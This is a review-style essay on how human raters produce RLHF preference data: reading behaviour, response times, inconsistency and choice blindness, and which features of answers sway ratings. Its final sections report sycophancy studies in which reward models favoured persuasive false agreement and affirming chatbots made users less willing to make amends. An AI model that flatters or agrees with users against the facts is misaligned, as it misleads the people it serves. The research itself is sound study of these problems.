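### What raters read before they choose

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, built a dataset called PreferRead that records which parts of the text people looked at while rating. They had three people rate each of 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Participants revealed the blurred text bit by bit by moving the mouse over it, so the mouse's path gave an estimate of what they were reading and for how long. The 300 participants, all native English speakers recruited through Prolific, received $3 each for a tutorial and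 ten pairs. The instructions, adapted from Anthropic's, told them to read the dialogue and both replies carefully and decide which reply was more helpful.

In 54% of trials, people went back to text they had already left. They returned to the reply they ended up choosing in 38.4% of cases, to the one they rejected in 25.4%, and to the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last. The team suggests that this was a final check before submitting. That may be right, but the order of reading doesn't show whether people had already decided, because looking at a reply for longer might also make them more likely to choose it.

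If a rater went back to answer A to check it before choosing it, the check was one-sided. She would read its praise again, but to find out what A left out, she would have to go back to the plan or to answer B.

Raters also often stopped before the end of a reply, and they skipped most towards the end. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the replies they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose. A stricter measure counts a word only if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters covered 55% of the words in the replies and 59% of those in the prompt. This understates how much they took in, because readers pass quickly over words such as "the".

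Stopping early is harmless when a reply is obviously bad from its first line, but in the business-plan example it could decide the result. If B starts by summarising the plan and names the flaw in its last paragraph, a rater who stops halfway won't see the main reason to prefer it. A's omission is even easier to miss, because she has to read all of A to be sure it never mentions the flaw.

The mouse record is also limited evidence of what people thought. One participant compared two replies to a question about flavourings for beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade, while the other drifted into a claim that people use mayonnaise as a weapon. The participant spent a long time on the words about the weapon and then chose that reply. The record shows that the participant paid attention to the odd sentence, but not whether they found it funny or why they didn't count it against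 the reply.

Participants agreed with each other 59% of the time, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.25. People who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two replies. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These differences are small and could arise because some pairs are harder than others.

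De Langis and colleagues found no significant relation between how much of the text people read and agreement, and conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of ratings. But two raters who both stop before the flaw may well agree on A. The team warns that raters who skip endings could overlook relevant information, and suggests asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each reply.

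PreferRead's method probably made people read more slowly than usual, and some participants in a pilot study complained about this. PreferRead also left out the longest tenth of the texts, where raters may skip the most. Raters could therefore read less in their ordinary work than they did in this study.

### Why a quick choice can be a clear one

Tracking mouse movements requires special software, but any rating website can log how long a choice took. The standard model of choice times can explain much of the difference between fast and slow clicks without treating the fast ones as gut reactions and the slow ones as considered judgments.

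Psychologists have used this model, called the drift-diffusion model, since the 1970s. It represents a decision as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero, moves up when something favours A and down when something favours B, and also wobbles at random. The person chooses A if the tally reaches an upper limit, a, and B if it reaches the lower limit, −a. The tally's average rate of movement, called the drift, is the difference between the values that the person places on the two options. With r for this difference, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give these formulas for the simplest version of the model:

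P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average time = a × tanh(ar) / r

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. If the two options have equal value, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with 2ar as the gap between scores, so the drift-diffusion model makes the same kind of prediction about choices and also predicts the time.

The limit a represents caution, or how much evidence a person wants before choosing. The table gives the results for four imaginary raters, who all value A more highly. The units of time are arbitrary.

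| Rater | Difference in value (r) | Caution (a) | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, ordinary caution | 0.4 | 1 | 69% | 0.95 |
| Strong preference, ordinary caution | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Weak preference, hasty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Weak preference, very cautious | 0.4 | 2 | 83% | 3.32 |

Of the two raters with ordinary caution, the one with the stronger preference takes about half as long to choose. But the hasty rater is faster than both, even though her preference is weak and her choices are close to random. A company that treated speed as a sign of strong preference would give her ratings the most weight.

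The model also doesn't distinguish feelings from reasons. The value a rater places on A could come from enjoying its warmth or from checking its figures, and a strong preference of either kind leads to a quick choice. A rater torn between two feelings may take a long time.

Ian Krajbich and colleagues raised this objection in 2015 to studies that used response times to infer whether people are intuitively selfish or generous. Once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option, neither selfish nor generous choices were systematically faster. They could reproduce, remove or reverse the earlier link between speed and selfishness by changing the options they offered.

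People also make moral judgments faster when the choice is clearer to them. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) studied answers to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They analyzed 22,451 judgments from 1,727 people in the United States, leaving out any that took more than two minutes. Their model used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as age, then used those weights to estimate how likely the person was to choose each outcome. On average, people answered faster when the model gave one outcome a much higher probability than when it gave both about the same probability, even though every dilemma was about who should die.

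### What times add to recorded choices

Response times can't identify feelings, but they could help to show how strong a preference is. Once a preference is strong, it is hard to tell from choices alone how strong it is. In the drift-diffusion model with a limit of 1, raising the difference in value from 2 to 3 increases the chance of choosing A only from 98.2% to 99.8%, a change that would take many ratings to detect. The average response time, however, falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that it grows much more slowly when their method adds response times. But they used the drift-diffusion model to generate the response times in their experiments, so the results don't show that real raters' times follow the model.

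Response times could also show whether a minority cares more than the majority. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, A may win most of the votes even though the average preference favours B. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices combined with response times can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. They tested the method on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 decisions, the estimate that used response times had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 or 0.994, which is already close.

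The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious. As the table shows, differences in caution can change response times more than differences in preference do, and crowdworkers paid by the task have an incentive to rush. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time, and discuss possible adjustments.

Response times also include reading, but the drift-diffusion formulas cover only the time spent deciding. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the rest of the response time may depend on the text. The two replies in a PreferRead pair total 272 words on average. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading them takes more than a minute, and deciding may take only a few seconds more.

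Results from real ratings of text are less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four ratings for each pair of answers. They compared response times only within one person's ratings, and trained a reward model to score two answers further apart when the rater had chosen quickly. Response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. Agreement among the four raters worked better, and using it in place of speed raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for such models, by 3.0 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Using raters' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

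Response times may have failed here because MultiPref's raters also had to explain their choices and judge several qualities separately, which took extra time. A simpler task might give better results. So far, the evidence that response times improve reward models comes from simulations and from choices much simpler than choosing between two pieces of advice.

### When the important difference is hard to see

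A vote that splits almost evenly seems to show that two answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it can also mean that raters missed the difference. In Xing's terms, a comparison may be "hard because close" or "hard because hidden". The log-odds of choosing B, which is the gap between scores in the Bradley–Terry model, become

η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better B would seem to someone who had considered everything relevant. The multiplier β is how much of this difference the rater picks up, and η is a bias towards one answer regardless of its merits, such as a liking for a familiar format.

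Suppose B is better by 3 because it names the flaw, and A's warmth gives it a pull of 0.5. With full attention, β is 1, so the log-odds are 2.5 and 92% of raters choose B. If raters skim and β falls to 0.1, the log-odds are −0.2 and only 45% choose B. An ordinary reward model trained on these ratings would score A slightly higher. More ratings from the same hurried raters would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

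Xing suggests that response times could help separate the two kinds of difficulty, and supports this with data from an earlier experiment on perception. In 31,854 trials, 25 people decided which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other. Response times carried a little: people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. People's sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of about six.

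But everyone in that experiment could see both bars. A rater may not notice a flaw in a business plan, and then the flaw adds nothing to her tally of evidence, so her response time will be about the same as if it didn't exist. Response times can show how large a difference seemed to her, but to find out what she missed, someone has to point out the flaw and ask her again.

Very short response times are still useful, because they can show that a rater didn't have enough time to judge. Someone who chooses between two long answers within three seconds has not read them, which is a good reason to set her rating aside, whatever led her to choose as she did.

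### Whether strain changes what raters prefer

Working conditions could also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of distressing or stressful work shift what raters prefer. Some raters compare replies to people in crisis, and they may also label violent or abusive material for other projects. The paper suggests that raters under this strain may favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, and take longer to turn to advice. Raters who work for the same contractor share many working conditions, so their preferences might shift in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the shift.

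The proposal is untested, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference raters underwent such a change or that one affected any particular model. They expect the effect mainly on prompts about distress, crisis, loneliness or loss, so ratings of business advice might be unaffected. Psychological strain is well documented among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but much less so among people who compare answers. Even evidence that those raters are under strain would not show that the strain changes their choices.

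One of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation should grow as she sees more distressing content. Testing this requires companies' records of who rated what and when. A drift toward validation over a working session would support the idea if it remained after researchers accounted for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. If ratings stayed stable under the same controls, the idea would look much weaker.

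The other predictions are about finished models' answers, which outsiders can study. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests, and cases on the border between giving support and refusing for safety. Researchers would collect at least five answers per prompt from each model and measure features such as how soon an answer validates the person's feelings. One measure is (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of moves that affirm feelings and R is the number that turn to solutions or sources of help. An answer with five affirming moves and one redirecting move would score 3.

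This audit can't establish what caused a model's style. The company might have wanted a warmer assistant, or the style might come from other training data. The first planned trial compares three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model trained on preference ratings from GPT-4o, so finding the predicted style there would be weak evidence of strain in human raters. The authors describe the trial as a test of their measurements, and say that showing a cause would take data on individual raters or controlled experiments.

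Studies of other kinds of judgment give only limited support for a strong effect of mood. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people reported greater satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer first drew attention to the weather. They concluded that people use their current mood as information when they make a judgment. But in 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable link between weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans, and nine experiments published by Stevie Yap and colleagues in 2017 found much weaker effects of mood than the early studies had. A 2019 study of crowdworkers by Mengdie Zhuang and Ujwal Gadiraju is closer to rating work. It found that workers' moods were related to how rewarding they found a set of information-finding tasks, but it didn't find the same influence on their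 performance.

None of these studies asked people to choose between two answers from a language model, and a passing mood may affect ratings differently from months of distressing work. A developer could test the short-term effect fairly easily by giving raters the same ordinary pairs of answers after either distressing or neutral prompts, in random order. If the distressing prompts made raters more likely to choose a particular answer, that would be direct evidence that their state of mind affected the rating.

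## Test whether raters give the same answer twice

If a rater has a settled view of two answers, she should choose the same one when she sees them again. This is the easiest of the four checks to run, because a researcher doesn't have to decide which answer is better or which features matter. Versions of the test differ in what changes between the two showings.

| What changes | In the business-plan example | What a different verdict suggests |
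|---|---|---|
| Only the time | The rater sees the same two answers a week later | She had no opinion, or only a weak one |
| The wording | The task asks which answer is "more helpful", then which "assists the user better" | She formed her opinion from the words in front of her |
| The order | Answer A appears on the left, then on the right | She favours one position, or reads one answer more carefully |
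| The case, but not the issue | Another plan has another flaw, which the warm answer again misses | She has no general view about warmth and candour, or the cases differ in a way that matters to her |

An option's position can strongly affect whether people choose it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

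### What survey researchers learned by asking again

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, a person's earlier answer barely helped to predict the later one. The clearest case was a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business. People's answers differed no more over four years than over two, so they weren't slowly changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

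Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway because they want to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change a great deal when "I don't know" is an option, and many rating tasks don't offer it. But Christopher Achen offered another explanation for Converse's evidence in 1975, arguing that vague questions caused much of the instability and that people's underlying opinions looked far steadier once he allowed for this.

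In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different problem when they offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Slovic argued in a 1995 review that people often have no existing ranking of their options, so they construct a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to their attention. Pricing a bet draws their attention to the size of the win, while choosing between bets draws it to the odds.

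The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of opinions in 1992. He thought people hold many, sometimes conflicting, considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind. A rater may choose B just after remembering a friend's bankruptcy, but A on a day when she remembers a discouraging boss. A constructed preference like hers carries some information, unlike a non-attitude, because both memories concern things she cares about.

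Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They argue that developers should ask whether ratings are preferences before asking how to combine them. They expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and less stable ones on questions of value, such as whether something is harmful or politically neutral. They grant that if a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference is a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores.

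### Similar items in two datasets

To find out how often raters contradict themselves, the team used two public datasets. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. People scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the website stored as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They first scored up to four answers from different models, then continued with the model they had scored highest, which gave them two answers at each later turn.

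The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. They rated users' requests, not models' answers, so their scores are only indirect evidence about preference ratings.

Neither team had set out to retest its raters, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-comparison program to find pairs of prompts that were similar in meaning and had been scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a single rater's scores.

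| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average gap between the scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures don't fit together well. If four-fifths of the gaps were below 15 points, the others would have to average almost 60 to produce an overall average of 23.7. In an appendix, the team uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs and finds 55% of them inconsistent, which fits the median in the table much better. That larger pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, since 8,011 opening prompts with four answers each would yield about 48,000 such pairs. If so, many of the "inconsistent" raters liked one answer more than another. Even among the 136 pairs, only 65 had identical answers.

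The PluriHarms rate has a different weakness, which is that similar prompts may differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each seed prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same seed into the dataset. If two versions differ in harm, a careful rater should score them differently. The 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri's team judged one prompt to be worse than the other in four of those pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, as the team expected.

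### Forty-four identical answers

The stronger evidence comes from a much smaller set. Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers then sorted the pairs by what seemed to have gone wrong.

| Class | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
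| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion about the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

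A rater who gives the same greeting scores of 10 and 100 can hardly have a settled view of it. But the classes are the team's interpretation. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The team decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, and classed all 18 inconsistent pairs with generic content as non-attitudes. They present the strong link between content and class as support for their scheme, but that link follows largely from how they sorted the pairs. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and that nobody can observe what a rater was thinking.

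The different scores for the greeting have other possible explanations. Someone who says hello again and gets the same line might reasonably like it less. In four of the nine PRISM examples the team prints, one of the scores is exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some raters may not have moved it. PRISM also showed two answers from the same model at every turn after the first, so a person could have scored identical answers within moments of each other, although the team describes the repeats as separate occasions.

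The team selected the 44 pairs for their large gaps, so the pairs can't show how common such gaps are. Kirk and colleagues provide a comparison from a different set of 44 cases, in which two or more models gave the same person exactly the same answer, usually in the same turn. The median gap between the scores was 1 point and the average was 5.8. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, their scores differed by 35.4 points on average. People evidently give identical answers similar scores when they see them together, but they might not if they saw them a week apart.

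### The same request in other words

For the remaining three PluriHarms pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts were equivalent and deserved the same score. The rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help running a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to the equivalent request.

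Raters were much more consistent when the case was clear. Only 5% gave ratings more than 30 points apart on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% on two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24% on the reactor prompts. This supports the reply, which the team accepts, that people have stable views on clear-cut cases.

The wording alone may not have caused the differences. One reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown, and raters scored the first about 15 points higher on average. Someone who doesn't know how reactors work might reasonably see ignoring alarms as more clearly reckless. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the team recommends that others check those decisions. The team's follow-up survey had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%)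 changed their scores by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This filter didn't use repeated or reworded items. For each rater, the team measured how much her scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, and compared this with random groups of prompts:

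inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within a theme / expected variance in a random group of the same size

A ratio near 1 means her scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The team treats a low ratio as a sign of valid preferences. But prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives 90 to everything about animal cruelty will have a low ratio. Another rater might give 5 to a vet's question and 95 to a request for help with torture, and her ratio will be higher because she read the prompts more closely. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic.

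Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Filtering would therefore make the verdicts stricter, but the team has no independent evidence that the stricter verdicts are more considered.

The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two results. Li's team simulated panels of five raters, and a panel found a prompt harmful if most of its members scored it above 50. Panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Panels of the less consistent raters reversed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28, about 18.7% of 150. Reversals should also be more common in this dataset than in most, because the team deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

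Ghafouri's team found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting for those traits. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Whether it is only carelessness or noise

Carelessness probably doesn't explain all the inconsistencies in ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that they persist among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, and that they vary with content and wording. But a rater can pass an attention check and still tire later, and she is most likely to slip on a hard case. The distinction may make little practical difference to a developer, because a careless rater's clicks deserve no more weight than those of someone with no opinion.

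Better statistics would probably solve only part of the problem. A reward model can include an error rate for each rater or each kind of prompt, so that erratic ratings count for less. Ghafouri's team acknowledges that such models exist but thinks random answers and wording effects need different treatment. This seems right, because correcting for random errors doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If a phrase pushes most raters in the same direction, the developer will notice only after trying another phrase.

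### Defending an answer one did not choose

Some experiments suggest that people can lose track of a choice within seconds. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials, and many explained a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

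In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the trick to preference ratings. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Workers pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did.

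One worker chose an answer explaining that people had associated Venus, the morning star, with the Devil. The next page showed the answer the worker had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun, and the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

But such clear cases were a minority. Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu reports that the results were then checked by hand. In 42 of the 200 cases, the worker's reasons fitted the swapped answer. In 69, they fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen, and in 71 they were too vague ("Good response. I like it") to match to either. The 69 cases are some evidence that workers remembered what they had liked, even though they didn't object to the swapped answer.

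Some workers may have noticed the swap without saying so. Wu cites a 2025 study in which changes in people's pupils suggested that some had detected swaps they didn't report. In Wu's own experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness, and nine who had not objected at the time described the swap in a later questionnaire. A paid worker might assume the website has made a mistake and see no point in objecting.

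Wu replies that this makes no difference to a developer, because rating platforms record only choices. That would be a good reply if something were altering the recorded choices, as Wu did deliberately in a separate experiment on reward models. But in ordinary rating work, the platform records the choice before anyone writes a justification. Wu also never asked the workers to choose again, so they might have made the same choice every time. The experiment with the workers is more relevant to the written reasons that some developers collect, which may be rationalisations.

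Choice blindness also makes retests harder to interpret. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped face as their choice were more likely to choose it later. Explaining a choice, or just believing one made it, can apparently help create a preference. A rater who gives the same answer twice may therefore be following her first answer.

### What a changed answer shows

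A rater who chooses A one day and B a few days later probably had no settled preference between them, unless she learned something relevant in between, such as how cash flow works. The change is evidence that her first choice wasn't a considered judgment, but it isn't evidence that the choice came from a feeling. Someone who hates blunt criticism will choose A both times, while a rater who weighs the flaw against the need for encouragement may decide differently each time.

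Retests also can't reveal that raters understand "helpful" differently, because each can apply her own meaning consistently. To find this out, a researcher has to ask raters what they took the word to mean or compare how different groups use it.

### Repeat a small share of the pairs

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. Reversing the order of the answers on some of the repeats can expose a rater who always clicks on the left, because she will then choose a different answer. Developers should also let raters say that they are unsure, and should not pay them for consistency, because that would reward them for remembering their earlier clicks.

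Here is an example with invented figures. Five raters each compare 2,000 pairs, and the developer shows each of them 100 of those pairs again. Suppose that a rater has a settled answer on a share k of the pairs and clicks at random on the rest. She will then repeat her choice on all the settled pairs and on half of the others, so the share of repeated choices, s, is

s = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2s − 1

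| Repeated pairs (invented figures) | Same choice both times | Estimated share with a settled answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 400 (80%) | 60% |
| 200 in which one answer is clearly better | 190 (95%) | 90% |
| 300 requests for advice | 210 (70%) | 40% |
| 400 from four of the raters | 344 (86%) | 72% |
| 100 from the fifth rater | 56 (56%) | 12% |

The fifth rater could well be clicking at random, since someone who did so would have about a one in seven chance of matching her own earlier answers at least 56 times in 100. The developer could drop her ratings or give them less weight. The advice requests need a different remedy, because all the raters may be struggling with them. Clearer instructions, more time or raters who know the subject might help, but dropping those pairs would remove the questions on which human judgment matters most.

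The estimates depend on the assumption that raters either have a settled answer or click at random. A rater who has a slight preference in every pair, and follows it 89% of the time, would also repeat 80% of her choices. Ghafouri's team suggests at least 15–20 repeats for each rater, but someone who matches herself on 16 of 20 pairs could have a true match rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Twenty repeats can identify a rater who clicks at random but are too few to rank the others reliably.

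The repeats add a modest cost. In an example of the same size from Ghafouri's team, 500 extra ratings at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But the repeats would not expose a rater who always chose the warmer answer.

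## Test which features of an answer move the rating

A rater who always chooses the warmer answer will pass a retest because she chooses consistently. Researchers therefore need the third check, which tests whether ratings respond to relevant features. For business advice, those would normally include accuracy and usefulness, but ratings also respond to agreement, praise, warmth, confident wording, length and layout.

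Some of these features affect ratings through the rater's feelings. People enjoy being praised and agreed with, and warmth is pleasant even to a bystander. Raters more often use length and layout as shortcuts. A rater who can't tell whether advice is sound may assume that a long answer with headings took more care, even if she doesn't enjoy reading it. Confident wording could work either way, by reassuring her or by suggesting that the writer knows the subject. Giving raters more time or choosing more knowledgeable ones would reduce their need for shortcuts, but it may not reduce the effect of praise, which experts may like as much as anyone.

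Researchers look for influences in raters' choices because raters may not accurately report what influenced them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the features that people said had guided their moral decisions with the features that predicted their choices. On one measure, the mismatch was largest among the people whose choices were most stable, probably because they relied on very few features but named more.

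### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for them in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A feature, φ, counted as 1 if it favoured answer A, −1 if it favoured B, and 0 if neither. The team then estimated a weight, α, for each feature:

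P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between scores calculated from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs held back from the analysis, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, all else equal.

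A preference for agreement isn't always a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or resistance. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and then score how much each answer agreed with it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. In tests on 398 examples, the model matched people's judgments about 92% of the time.

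They applied it to Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where members of the public vote between answers from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | When the two differed, share choosing the more agreeable |
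|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The average preference for agreement is modest, and in Community Alignment it is almost zero. It also depends on whether the user is right. For valid factual claims, the gap between the first and third columns was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it fell to 3.4 points in Anthropic's data but rose to 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer for these claims. When the stakes were high, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more and Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it less.

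Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. That seems fair for the averages, but the Chatbot Arena figure is worrying because its voters are real users judging answers to their own messages. The comparison between datasets is rough, though, because they cover different topics and the gaps aren't adjusted for other differences between the answers. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer may have come from a model that was better in some other way.

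Raters can also prefer agreement because it is persuasive. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote two kinds of reply to a user who believed one. The first corrected the user and explained why. The second agreed with the user, and to make it as convincing as possible, the team generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. For the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

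The crowdworkers were not the users in these exchanges, so the replies were not flattering them. Those who chose the false reply probably believed it, which is a different problem from a user enjoying being told she is right. It calls for raters who know the subject or can look it up.

### When the flattery is about the rater

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied that user in two experiments on personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where members had decided the poster was in the wrong. Each participant read one answer, which either took the poster's side or said the poster was at fault. Each version was written in both a machine-like and a friendly style, with the same content.

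In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. In both experiments, people rated the quality of the affirming answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the affirming model more and reported being 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

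The affirming answers made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. Yet these people called their chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other participants did, so they apparently experienced their approval as an assessment of the advice.

The comparison chatbot in the second experiment was instructed to find fault with participants, even in ambiguous disputes, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Some of the difference could come from a reasonable dislike of unfair criticism. The first experiment avoids part of this problem because outside readers had already judged the writer to be wrong.

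The first experiment also separates agreement from tone. A friendly style didn't change people's views about who was right, but it affected what they thought of the model. The reported coefficients imply that taking the writer's side increased willingness to return by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale with a machine-like style, but only about 0.3 with a friendly one. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests a friendly tone can make criticism easier to accept.

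Later experiments also found that people favor models that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them. They also found that validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while a one-sided choice of facts made people's opinions more extreme.

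### The GPT-4o update

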